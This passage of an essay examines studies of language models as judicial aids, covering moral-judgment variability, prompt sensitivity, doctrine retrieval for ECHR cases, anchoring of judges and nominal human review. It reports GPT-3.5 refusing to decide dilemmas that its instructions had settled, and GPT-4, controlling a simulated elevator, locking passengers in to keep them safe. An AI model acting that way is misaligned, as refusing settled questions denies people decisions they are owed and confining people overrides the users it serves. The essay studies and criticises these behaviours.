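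Part of this decline comes from how the measure is calculated. A model that always gave the majority answer would differ from the human split by 5 points where people divide 95/5 and by 45 points where they divide 55/45. Choosing at random with equal odds would differ by only about 5 points in the second case, but would be an unacceptable way for a court to decide. A model scores better by matching the spread of human answers, so it scores worse for the consistency that equal treatment requires. The results do not establish that models sided with the minority in contested cases, but they do mean that a judge can learn little from a model's firm verdict about whether people agree.

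The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values than people's did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned into 60 types, such as autonomy, care and honesty. The ten most common types made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. A judge who reads many drafts written by models might rarely see the less common considerations that human colleagues would raise.

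Forum members are not a representative sample of the public. They write in English, chose to comment, and probably reflect mostly Western norms. But they judged detailed everyday conflicts, which resemble the eviction case more than trolley problems do.

### The same dispute in different words

A court also needs to know whether a model responds to the dispute or to how someone describes it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests this with 2,939 dilemmas from the same forum, which another model rewrote without changing the underlying conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault.

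Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing a detail about the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. Chance could explain this, since 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the models judged the same text again. Changing the narrative perspective altered 24.3% of verdicts, and the effect was strongest when a first-person account became a story about "the main person". These versions also dropped the forum's own vocabulary, so the change in perspective may not account for the whole effect.

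Attempts to influence the verdict had less effect, and the effect was not always the intended one. Adding that other people blamed the narrator made the models blame the narrator more often. But adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" also slightly increased the blame. Some of these additions could count as evidence, so a model that reacts to them is not necessarily making a mistake.

In the eviction case, the file might contain the tenant's letter, his lawyer's pleading and a clerk's neutral summary. If the choice among them changes the proposal, the result depends partly on who describes the hardship. A tenant without a lawyer might be at a disadvantage, or might benefit from sounding sincere, and the experiment cannot show which.

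The format of the request also affected the verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to the *system prompt*, a separate field for standing instructions, changed 22.5%. For GPT-4.1, that move changed 39%. These percentages come from only 100 unaltered texts, which the researchers chose so that each kind of verdict appeared equally often. Some of the rarer verdicts are especially unstable, so the rates would probably be lower in an ordinary mix of disputes. But a software supplier could make either change during a routine update without telling the court.

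Verdicts were least stable in the contested cases. When a model had originally blamed nobody, the rewritten versions changed its verdict 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% when it had blamed only the other party. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking), and changes to the form of the request still altered about 19% of their verdicts.

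### Which circumstances should change the answer

Some changes to a dilemma's description should affect a moral judgment. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied changes known to influence people in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They started with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, for example by killing a gang leader to rescue hostages. They then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering more vividly or turned strangers into the decision-maker's family.

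The 22 models tested came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and included Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered each dilemma 60 times, with the questions and answer order varied so that accidental wording effects would largely cancel out. Almost all the models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The size of the shift depended little on how strictly a model followed the rules at the outset.

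People's judgments also shifted, but for different reasons. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, turning strangers into family had the largest effect, about 12 points, and spelling out the benefits had the smallest, about 8. Most models shifted most when the benefits were spelled out. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas also did not predict whether it would shift in the same cases as they did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts were closer to theirs than Claude Sonnet 4.5's were. These comparisons are rough because they cover only 20 dilemmas, but they suggest that a court cannot assume a model tested on one version of a case will handle the variations as people would.

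Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal AI system might need to be less sensitive to context so that it keeps strictly to the rules. That would be too crude for the hardship clause, because the decision has to take into account how severe the tenant's lung disease is, but should not be influenced by how vividly his lawyer describes it. The statute determines whether it also matters that the flat is for the landlady's son, even if most people would be moved by that.

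### How much the law's guidance could help

Models thus agree least with people, and their own verdicts are least stable, in the contested cases where a court would most need to rely on them. A defender of earlier use can reply that legal cases come with far more guidance than a forum post. The court in the eviction case has a statute, definitions, earlier rulings and a procedure for establishing the facts, so it does not have to ask what people in general think of the landlady.

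Russo and colleagues provide some support for this reply. Before each run, they gave the model a short, weighted list of values that people often mention when discussing that kind of dilemma, without the verdict. The average difference between the model's answers and people's fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 in the most divided cases. Part of the gain in divided cases may come from varying the lists, which also varied the answers. But random variation would have reduced agreement where nearly everyone held the same view, so it cannot explain the overall improvement. On 300 new dilemmas, the difference fell from 24 points to 11.

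A statute sets one standard for every judge, while these lists varied from run to run so that the answers would reproduce a range of opinions. Legal guidance may also fail to settle morally laden cases. Parties are more likely to settle a dispute that the statute and earlier rulings clearly decide, so the disputes that reach a judgment will often be those where reasonable people still disagree. Guidance also helps only if the model follows it, and GPT-4 often failed to do so when its prompt prohibited trading lives. None of these three studies gave the models a statute to apply, so they don't show how much of the disagreement a statute would remove.

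## Whether statutes and legal doctrine bind a model

Courts normally have much more guidance than a short principle like those in the trolley experiment. In their 2026 study of doctrine, Engel and colleagues therefore gave models real legal material and asked them to predict how the European Court of Human Rights would decide 13 cases on freedom of assembly.

Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects peaceful assembly but lets states restrict it for reasons such as public safety. The Court first asks whether the article covers the event and whether the state interfered with it. It then examines whether the interference had a legal basis, pursued a legitimate aim and was "necessary in a democratic society". Finally, it decides on consequences such as compensation. To judge necessity, the Court weighs competing interests, such as a protest and the smooth flow of traffic,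 so these cases are closer to the hardship clause than the trolley dilemmas are.

### Retrieval by passage and by concept

In every version of the test, a model read a short summary of the facts from the Court's registry, predicted whether the Court would find a violation and gave reasons. In the baseline it received nothing else. A second version added an outline of the four steps and the questions for each. The other four used *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software looked up relevant text in the Court's own guide to its Article 11 case law and added it to the prompt before the model answered.

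Retrieval by similar passages works much like a search engine. The researchers divided the guide into blocks of three paragraphs. Software turned each block into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then ranked the blocks against the facts of the case, once by meaning and once by shared keywords, and combined the ranks:

*score = 1/(60 + rank by meaning) + 1/(60 + rank by keywords)*

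A block ranked first by meaning but tenth by keywords scores 0.0307, slightly less than a block ranked third on both lists (0.0317). Another model reranked the 30 highest-scoring blocks, and the top 20 went into the prompt. In the eviction case, this method would easily find a ruling about a tenant with a lung disease. It might miss a ruling on landlords' legitimate interests if the file only mentions a son staying on a friend's sofa.

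The alternative is a map of legal concepts, called a *knowledge graph*. It links each step of the Article 11 test to its elements, to the questions a court must ask about them, and to precedents and example situations. A model reads the facts and picks three to seven starting points from a fixed list of 22. The software then follows the links to collect related questions and rulings. A map of housing law, for example, might link "hardship" to the question whether a move would endanger the tenant's health, and then to rulings on that question.

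The remaining two versions combined both methods. One put both sets of results into the prompt. In the other, called "fusion", GPT-5 first turned the results into an outline of the questions to answer, the evidence on each and the points likely to be decisive. The model under test still had to reach the legal conclusions itself.

### What the doctrine changed

The table shows averages calculated from the published figures for each model. The seven models are GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and GPT-5, which is counted once at each of two levels of reasoning.

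| Material supplied | Correct outcomes, all seven | Correct outcomes, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 only | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 73% | 71% | 0.64 |
| Outline of the doctrine | 75% | 77% | 0.64 |
| Similar passages | 80% | 100% | 0.68 |
| Map of concepts | 87% | 90% | 0.71 |
| Both | 90% | 100% | 0.71 |
| Both, fused | 96% | 92% | 0.78 |

The outline alone improved accuracy by 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Accuracy rose clearly only when the models also received the content of the case law. Engel and colleagues nevertheless write that all their interventions matter, and they recommend that legislators require models to justify decisions in the categories of existing doctrine. The outline version, which barely improved accuracy, comes closest to that requirement.

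The 23-point gain from fusion amounts to three more correct predictions out of 13. The analysis has 4,914 observations, but they repeat the same 13 cases across models, versions, runs and graders. Adding similar passages reduced GPT-5's score at the high reasoning level from 11 correct cases to 7. The Strasbourg court finds a violation in most of its judgments, so a model might do fairly well by always predicting one.

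Most of the models could have read the judgments during training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all 13 cases right from the facts alone, which may reflect memory as much as legal skill. The researchers chose cases decided after the training data of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ended, so these two models provide a cleaner test. Both got every case right with similar passages and did slightly worse with fusion, so the finding that more elaborate doctrine guides models better does not hold for them.

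Even this test may be partly contaminated. The guide dates from 2025 and could discuss some of the test cases, unless the researchers removed them. GPT-5, which wrote the fusion outlines, was trained on data up to September 2024 and might have known some of the results.

The answer score mainly measures the quality of the reasons. Other models graded these on eight criteria, such as depth of analysis and use of precedent, and some of the graders were also among the models tested. The largest gains were in citing precedents and sources, which retrieval had placed in the prompt. Engel and colleagues emphasise a composite score that also covers the quality of the retrieved text, and it rose more steeply, from 0.48 to 0.70. But for the two versions without retrieval, the published composite scores are only three quarters of the answer scores, as if those versions had earned zero for retrieval.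 By the study's formula, their composite scores should equal their answer scores, so the answer score is a fairer basis for comparison.

Real case law thus seems to move models' predictions towards the Court's decisions. But the experiment never changed the doctrine to see whether the predictions would follow, so this is evidence of agreement with the Court but not of fidelity to the doctrine.

### Stricter than human judges

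In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied cases where following the rule conflicts with doing justice in the individual case. They ran six vignette experiments with about 50,000 decisions, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

People balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons, and when told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules. Precedents and a duty to give reasons influenced people but had little effect on the models. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less strict, but they were still far stricter than people. The models were also predicting in the Strasbourg test, so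 they might be stricter if a court asked them to decide the same cases.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment previously run with 31 US federal judges. The task was to decide a simulated appeal based on a real war crimes prosecution. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant was described sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The judges were influenced by sympathy rather than precedent, while GPT-4o was strongly influenced by precedent but not by sympathy, much like law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

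The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises a second experiment, which Posner described in a lecture in April 2026. Human judges and models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

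Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions in the war crimes appeal but had little effect on the models in Katz and Zamir's vignettes. One possible explanation is that models use precedents that state the rule but give little weight to those in which judges softened it.

### When strictness is fidelity

Suppose the eviction statute gives tenants two months to object, and the sick tenant misses the deadline by a day. If the statute allows no exceptions, a judge who accepts the objection out of sympathy replaces parliament's choice with her own. A model that rejects the objection despite his illness is the more faithful agent. If he objects in time, the hardship clause applies, and parliament has ordered the court to consider his illness. A model that still treats the end of the lease as decisive does not follow the statute, even if its decision looks strict.

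Katz and Zamir's models switched from law to justice when told to, so a legislator who wants only one of the two to count could use them. But the hardship clause requires both the lease and the tenant's circumstances to count, and the models failed when they had to consider both law and justice. This fits the weakness suggested by the results of the balancing instruction in the trolley experiment. Katz and Zamir's experiments are better evidence of it because they used legal disputes and compared the models with people.

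Even a fixed deadline may be less strict than it looks. Under the absurdity doctrine, American courts can disregard a provision if applying it would produce a result that no reasonable person could endorse. Legislators who know this may leave out exceptions because they expect courts to supply them. A model that never makes an exception would then apply a harsher law than the legislators thought they were passing. Textualists would answer that courts should apply the words and leave exceptions to the legislature. A legislature that knew models would apply its future statutes could write more exceptions into them, but that would not help with statutes already in force.

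Posner is sceptical of strict models. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in his lecture. He argues that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, without the experience and institutional pressures that shape real decisions. This explains why models differ from judges, but it doesn't establish that models should imitate judges. If the law makes a defendant's likeability irrelevant, a model that learned to favour likeable defendants would resemble the judges more but follow the law less faithfully.

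Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o is strict even when nobody has asked it to be. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes a related experiment in which people sometimes gave up contractual rights or shared a loss when the other party faced genuine hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both morally and legally correct. This behaviour breaks no law, because a private party is free to insist on its rights. But a court would still want to know whether the same strictness affects the model's proposals under a clause that requires it to take hardship seriously.

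Strictness also cannot settle a question that the law leaves open. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* (Vanderbilt Law School), Rizner and Krzus (2025) report asking five models whether a party should break a contract when it has a better offer and can fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in only 3.9% of cases. Adding a clause that fixed the compensation in advance raised the rate by about 9 points on average, roughly a tenth of the gap between those two models. Telling the models to act as attorneys made some more likely to recommend breach and others less likely. The models were advising a party rather than judging a case, but a court that relies on a model to fill in an open standard also risks an outcome that depends on which model it uses.

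### Different questions, different meanings

Some American judges have asked models what the words in a legal text ordinarily mean. In an insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". He reasoned that models train on such a wide range of writing that they can predict how ordinary people use words.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this idea on 138 invented insurance disputes. They asked GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models about each dispute in nine ways, and compared the answers with those of 1,338 American native speakers. Some versions of the question only changed "yes or no" to "no or yes" or swapped the order of two options. Others asked whether the customer was *not* covered, or whether the model disagreed that he was covered.

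Slight changes of this kind could reverse a model's conclusion. The models agreed with people at most moderately, and only some models did so, on some versions of the question. Purushothama and colleagues also cite Jonathan Choi, who tested 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions and found that the answers depended heavily on the wording.

Questions with several negatives confuse people too, and most of the tested models were smaller than those a court would probably buy. But the order of "yes" and "no" should never affect a model's answer about whether a trampoline is landscaping. A lawyer could also try many versions of a question and show the judge only the one that favours her client. A court that wants to use a model this way should at least ask the question in many forms and check how much the answers vary.

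Other evidence suggests that a legal text can guide models well. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked laypeople, experienced lawyers and models to predict it from the rest. Laypeople were right about half the time, lawyers 59% of the time and models 88%. When the researchers changed other terms in a contract, the models' predictions moved in the direction those changes implied. This comes closer to testing responsiveness than the Strasbourg experiment, because the researchers varied the text.

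However, about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals, not from the particular contract. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. Fidelity matters most where a legislator has departed from what is usual. Arbel and Hoffman also exclude from their argument gaps that the parties left because they disagreed, whereas a parliament may have left "hardship" open for that reason.

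### Reducing a contested word to one reading

"Hardship" is ambiguous, since it could cover illness, poverty or emotional distress. It is also vague, because even if it covers only illness, the word doesn't specify how ill the tenant must be. A model that proposes nine months for the tenant has decided what counts as hardship and how severe it must be, possibly without mentioning either decision.

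Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that open terms are useful because they make people compare readings and justify their choice, and let a term's meaning develop through disagreement. When a model picks one reading of a term that legitimately has several, its criteria can replace the user's while the result looks neutral. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts". The district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book, so in practice the model's reading determined what the phrase covered.

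Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a judge also has to settle on one reading, and that a model often has to choose one to be useful. But they see three differences: a single model can apply its reading to an enormous number of cases, users tend to take its fluent answer as final, and nobody can appeal against its reading as they could against an official's. Their argument is conceptual, so it does not establish how often models settle on one reading or whether judges consider more. The danger is probably greatest when a decision aid gives a judge only one reading before she has thought of others. She could avoid some of it by asking for the best case for each reading and deciding between them herself.

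Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen raise a more fundamental objection, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025). They hold that a judge who asks a model for a law's ordinary meaning replaces her own determination of the law with a prediction of many people's subjective judgments, including their biases. On this view, more accurate predictions would not help, because deciding what the law is remains the judge's task.

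### Examples, fine-tuning and rules of interpretation

A court could try to correct a model by adding decided cases and their outcomes to the prompt. Precedents had little effect in Katz and Zamir's experiments, but the Strasbourg guide, which contains many precedents, improved predictions. The guide also states general principles, so it is unclear how much the cases contributed. A useful test would use a series of cases that differ in only one respect, such as rulings that granted a year for severe lung disease, three months for a moderate case and nothing for mild asthma.

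Developers could also *fine-tune* a model on case files paired with the courts' decisions, which would let it learn from thousands of rulings, far more than fit into a prompt. But no published study appears to have tested whether this makes a leading model more faithful to the legislator in morally laden cases. Engel and colleagues also do not know how far the models they tested had already been trained to follow existing doctrine.

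Fine-tuning would also teach the model any biases in the rulings, including sympathies like those of the 31 federal judges, and could make it slower to follow a change in the law. In the earlier example of a parliament that tightens the hardship clause, a model trained on the old rulings would have learned to grant 50 postponements of eviction that the new law no longer allows, and at first there would be no new rulings to retrain it on. With retrieval, the court could replace the old guide on the day the amendment took effect. The model might still tend towards the old result, so the court would have to test it again.

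A court could also tell the model *how* to interpret its instructions. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) shows why this may be necessary. The researchers had GPT-4 control an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. When two passengers wanted to reach the lobby during a deadly epidemic, GPT-4 locked them in to keep them safe. It later released them, reasoning that further confinement would do more harm than good. GPT-4 applied the same rule differently depending on how it understood "harm".

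He and colleagues tried two remedies on 5,000 scenarios taken from real conversations with chatbots. One was to add interpretive instructions modelled on the canons that judges use. The other was to revise an ambiguous rule repeatedly until interpreters agreed more often on whether an answer complied with it. Both remedies significantly reduced disagreement, measured by *entropy*. For a yes-or-no verdict, entropy is 0 if all interpreters agree and 1 bit, the maximum, if they split evenly.

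Agreement among interpreters helps in treating like cases alike, but they can all agree on a reading that the legislator would have rejected. Revising the rule can also narrow it. If "hardship" became "a medically certified danger to life", models would probably apply it very consistently, but the tenant's poverty or his child's schooling would no longer count. Parliament may have chosen the open word so that such circumstances could count. He et al. compare their revisions to rulemaking by agencies, but an agency needs a mandate to make such rules, and so would whoever revises the clause for the court's model. Coan and Surden (2024), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, argue that models cannot remove the need for human judgment in constitutional law. Here too, someone has to choose the canons and approve the revised wording.

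### What the stated reasons reveal

Engel and colleagues chose to study doctrine because judges and models must both use it to justify their decisions. But in Katz and Zamir's experiments, requiring models to give reasons hardly changed their responses. The models may already have been working through the same considerations, or they may have reached the result first and written reasons to match. Posner thinks the legal arguments a model produces are plausible but may not be what motivates its decision.

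In the Strasbourg data, good reasons also seem to be weak evidence of a correct result. A randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher composite score than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With retrieval of similar passages, the relationship disappeared and may have reversed. A judge who checks only whether a draft is well argued could therefore easily approve a wrong result.

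Changing the input, for instance by removing the lung disease from the eviction file, tests more directly what drove a decision. Arbel and Hoffman could tell that contract terms influenced the models' predictions because the predictions changed when they changed the terms.

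## Models that advise while a human decides

The courts described earlier all have a human sign the decision, but a signature only shows who has the formal power to decide. An adviser with enough influence can decide the case in substance, as the EU's Court of Justice recognised for credit scores in the SCHUFA case. On a common view, these courts have delegated nothing, because the judge who signs is answerable for the result and can reject the draft, and the losing party can appeal as usual. Whether they have delegated the decision in substance depends on how much the model influences the judge, which is an empirical question.

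### How advice can settle a case

Suppose the judge in the eviction case would have granted four months without the model's advice. The model proposes nine. She finds that too generous and grants seven. She rejected the proposal, but it still moved her decision by three months. This pull of an initial number is called *anchoring*. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithmic advice, cites experiments that found anchoring in professional judges as well as jurors. The review also lists confirmation bias, which could lead a judge who starts from nine months to read the medical report mainly for evidence that supports that number.

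Time pressure makes judges more likely to accept a model's draft, because signing it takes a minute and rejecting it means writing new reasons. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports that the European Union has 22 judges for every 100,000 people, while Pakistan has fewer than two. Busy judges relied on advice long before computers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of judges who said they considered many factors when setting bail but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. This makes the comparison between models and human advisers less reassuring than courts suggest.

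A model's summary can determine the outcome of a case without recommending one. If it leaves out that the landlady's son has been offered a room from March, a conscientious judge can weigh everything in the summary and correct any sentence she disagrees with, but she won't notice the omission and will get the balance wrong. In Judicature's *Judging AI*, an American judge describes an interest in testing generative AI for summarising evidence and drafting factual findings. Drafting findings carries more risk, because the judge then applies the law to whatever facts the model has selected.

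### What judges do with risk scores

Most of the evidence on judges comes from American risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, some judges received recommendations from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. These judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges' error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool.

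A rate of 70% does not reveal how much the tool influenced anyone, because judges would often have reached the same result alone. Let *q* be the share of cases in which a judge's own view matches the advice, and *J* the share in which she adopts the advice whatever her own view. The two then agree in a share

*A = J + (1 − J)q*

of cases. If *A* is 70% and her own view would have matched in 60% of cases, *J* is 25%. If her own view would have matched in 70%, *J* is zero.

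*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges in much the same way and adds that *J* may grow as a judge sees advice in more of her cases. If so, a trial that gives advice in only some cases could understate the effect of a full rollout. This is theory, though, and a study of sentencing in Virginia found that the influence of the algorithm's recommendations declined over time.

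Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. They think this should calm fears of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other information should count as well. The finding is somewhat reassuring about machine advice in general, but less so about language models, because a risk score is only a number or category, whereas a language model can recommend a nine-month sentence and give three pages of persuasive reasons for it.

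Risk scores contain value judgments too. Somebody has to decide whether a 35% chance of reoffending counts as "high risk", which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call a normative choice. A judge who sees only the label may mistake that choice for part of the prediction.

Supporters of algorithmic advice can object that judges should follow it more often. In one simulation described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, following an algorithm's advice on pretrial release could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Such gains are a good reason to listen to a prediction that later events can confirm, but that reason doesn't extend to whether a year of security for the sick tenant was worth a year on a sofa for the landlady's son, because no later event will settle that question.

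### Trials with language models

In Pakistan, Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third received only the general course. Training in the tool increased its use fourfold compared with the general course. Districts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases, about 6.3% more at the median level of exposure, and slightly fewer parties appealed.

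The judges' opinions contained more text that software classified as AI-generated, but the researchers found little change in gender or religious bias in the wording. They did not measure whether judges weighed competing considerations differently in cases that required it. Fewer appeals could mean that the decisions were better or only that they were more persuasive. The training led judges to use AI more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, so training can influence how much of a decision judges hand over.

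Officials in Colorado tested a narrower tool. When someone claims unemployment benefits, an official may have to ask the claimant and the former employer why the job ended. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a model that suggests topics for these questions and drafts them. In a randomised trial on real past claims, officials rated the tool highly, but they worked no better or faster than colleagues without it. A judge's impression that a model helps her is therefore weak evidence that it does.

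The Colorado tool may have reduced differences between officials. That would be welcome if they had been treating similar claims differently for no good reason. But the data would look the same if a model had led them all to focus on the questions it emphasizes.

Results were better on a task with right answers. In *default judgments*, a creditor asks the court to rule against a debtor who has not responded. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps reviewers look for defects in these requests under California law, and found that people using it worked faster and more accurately. The study could measure accuracy because it used a set of cases with known defects, whereas decisions under the hardship clause have no known correct answers to check against.

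Many American judges still use these tools rarely or never. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 5.4% of the federal judges who responded used AI daily and 17% weekly, while 38.4% never used it. Any influence AI has on their decisions could grow considerably as its use becomes routine.

### Can a model change the judge's own morals?

An adviser might also change what a judge considers right, and so affect cases in which she does not consult it. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested this with two versions of GPT-4o, one arguing from deontological principles and the other from utilitarian ones.

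In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act produced the better overall outcome. In the other half it did not, so both moral principles opposed it. The standard formulas for separating the two inclinations use the share of harmful acts a person rejects in each half:

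*U = (share rejected when harm does not pay) − (share rejected when harm pays)*

*D = (share rejected when harm pays) / (1 − U)*

Someone who rejects 90% of the harmful acts when the harm does not lead to a better overall outcome, and 40% when it does, has a utilitarian score *U* of 0.5 and a deontological score *D* of 0.8. A person can therefore score high on both.

Each model strengthened the inclination its arguments supported and left the other roughly unchanged. After the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. But the final test used dilemmas participants had already discussed, so some may just have remembered the model's arguments about each case.

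A second experiment, with 274 Americans and a control group that used no model, also covered 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia, mandatory vaccination and more government surveillance. Neither model had discussed these policies. The deontological model strengthened people's deontological inclinations, which in turn made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies and reduced their agreement with 10. The utilitarian model had no significant effect on policy views through people's moral inclinations.

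The link between moral inclinations and policy views is less certain than the change in inclinations. The researchers could randomly assign the models but not the inclinations, so other differences between participants may explain part of the link.

Judges have legal training and a duty to apply the statute, which may make them harder to influence than these participants. They would also use a model for years rather than for one session. Lyu and colleagues built their models to argue consistently for one principle, while a court's model would probably have less obvious tendencies. Nobody appears to have tested whether a judge's view of what counts as hardship drifts towards the view reflected in her model's answers.

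### Sharing the blame with a machine

A judge may also want the model to influence her. Ordering a sick man out of his home is unpleasant, and it may feel easier if a machine has recommended it.

Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, studied this temptation with a game in which participants divided $10 between themselves and another person. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, but this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did so anyway, and they gave significantly less than the others. In a control condition, the researchers replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program to isolate the effect of seeing the machine as a responsible agent.

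Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and those with a more generous disposition were more likely to do so. The people who involved it therefore probably didn't give little just because they were more selfish to begin with. Tontrup and Sprigman think generous people feel worse about keeping the money and so gain more from sharing the responsibility. Participants who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to use it.

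The experiment suggests that a conscientious judge could be at least as tempted as a careless one to let a model take part in a decision that troubles her. It does not show that she would decide differently, because a judge keeps none of the money she awards. Having to sign the decision does little to reduce the temptation, since she can sign and still feel that the model shares the blame.

Other people may not see it that way. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. Participants considered divisions of money less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a person made them directly. The experiments measured appropriateness, which is not quite the same as blame. Still, a judge who feels relieved because the model proposed the eviction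 should not expect the tenant to think better of her for it.

### How little review looks fair

People generally consider a machine's judgment less fair than a human judge's. Engel and colleagues cite research in which people preferred a human even when they knew the machine was more accurate. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether adding a human closes this gap. In two experiments published in the *Journal of Legal Analysis*, 7,651 participants evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

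Adding the human reviewer eliminated the gap, even when the review was minimal. The researchers compared thorough with brief review, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, which summarises an earlier version of the study. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment, which also found that people saw joint human and AI decisions much as they saw human ones.

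The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

A court can therefore use a model without losing public confidence if it reviews the drafts carefully, but it can expect much the same confidence if it barely reads them. Chen and colleagues call this danger *human-washing*, in which nominal oversight can make a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. If the public does not distinguish thorough review from cursory review, a court under budget pressure has little reason to pay for thorough review.

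The participants were judging descriptions of procedures. A tenant who had just lost his home might ask harder questions, but he would seldom get answers. The judge's signature looks the same after two minutes on his file as after two hours, and telling the difference requires evidence from inside the court.

### An aid that hands the question back

One way to limit a model's influence is to have it decline to answer. Engel and colleagues liken GPT-3.5's refusals to Bickel's "passive virtues" and suggest that the model might count as the "least dangerous model". They warn that a model trained to answer every hard moral question could undermine the acceptance that courts depend on. Some of GPT-3.5's replies resembled judicial restraint because they stated that a language model *should not* decide a moral dilemma.

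The comparison suits a decision aid better than a judge. Engel and colleagues cite Ronald Dworkin's example of a judge who declares himself to be in a moral dilemma and does nothing. They object that such a judge puts his own conscience ahead of the people affected. If a decision aid declines to advise, the tenant and the landlady still get a ruling from the human judge.

But GPT-3.5's refusals were a poor guide to which cases were hard. Its refusal rate depended heavily on the instruction, even though the dilemmas were the same. In the footbridge case, the ban on trading lives clearly meant not pushing the man, but GPT-3.5 always refused to decide. A court aid that behaved like this would hand back questions that parliament had already settled.

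A better aid would answer only the questions the statute settles. In the eviction case, it could report that the man is a tenant, that he objected in time and that his illness counts as hardship. It would then note that the statute does not specify how much hardship is too much, and give the judge the closest rulings without proposing a number of months.

An aid that always answers has advantages too. The judge must decide anyway, a concrete proposal gives her something to criticise, and similar proposals in similar cases could reduce the differences between courts. Flags can also mislead her. Suppose 20 of 100 files require a contested value judgment and the aid flags 16 of them. If the judge assumes the other four are routine because they have no flag, and signs the drafts, the model has decided four cases that she should have decided herself. Flagging every file would avoid this only as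 long as she kept reading the flags.

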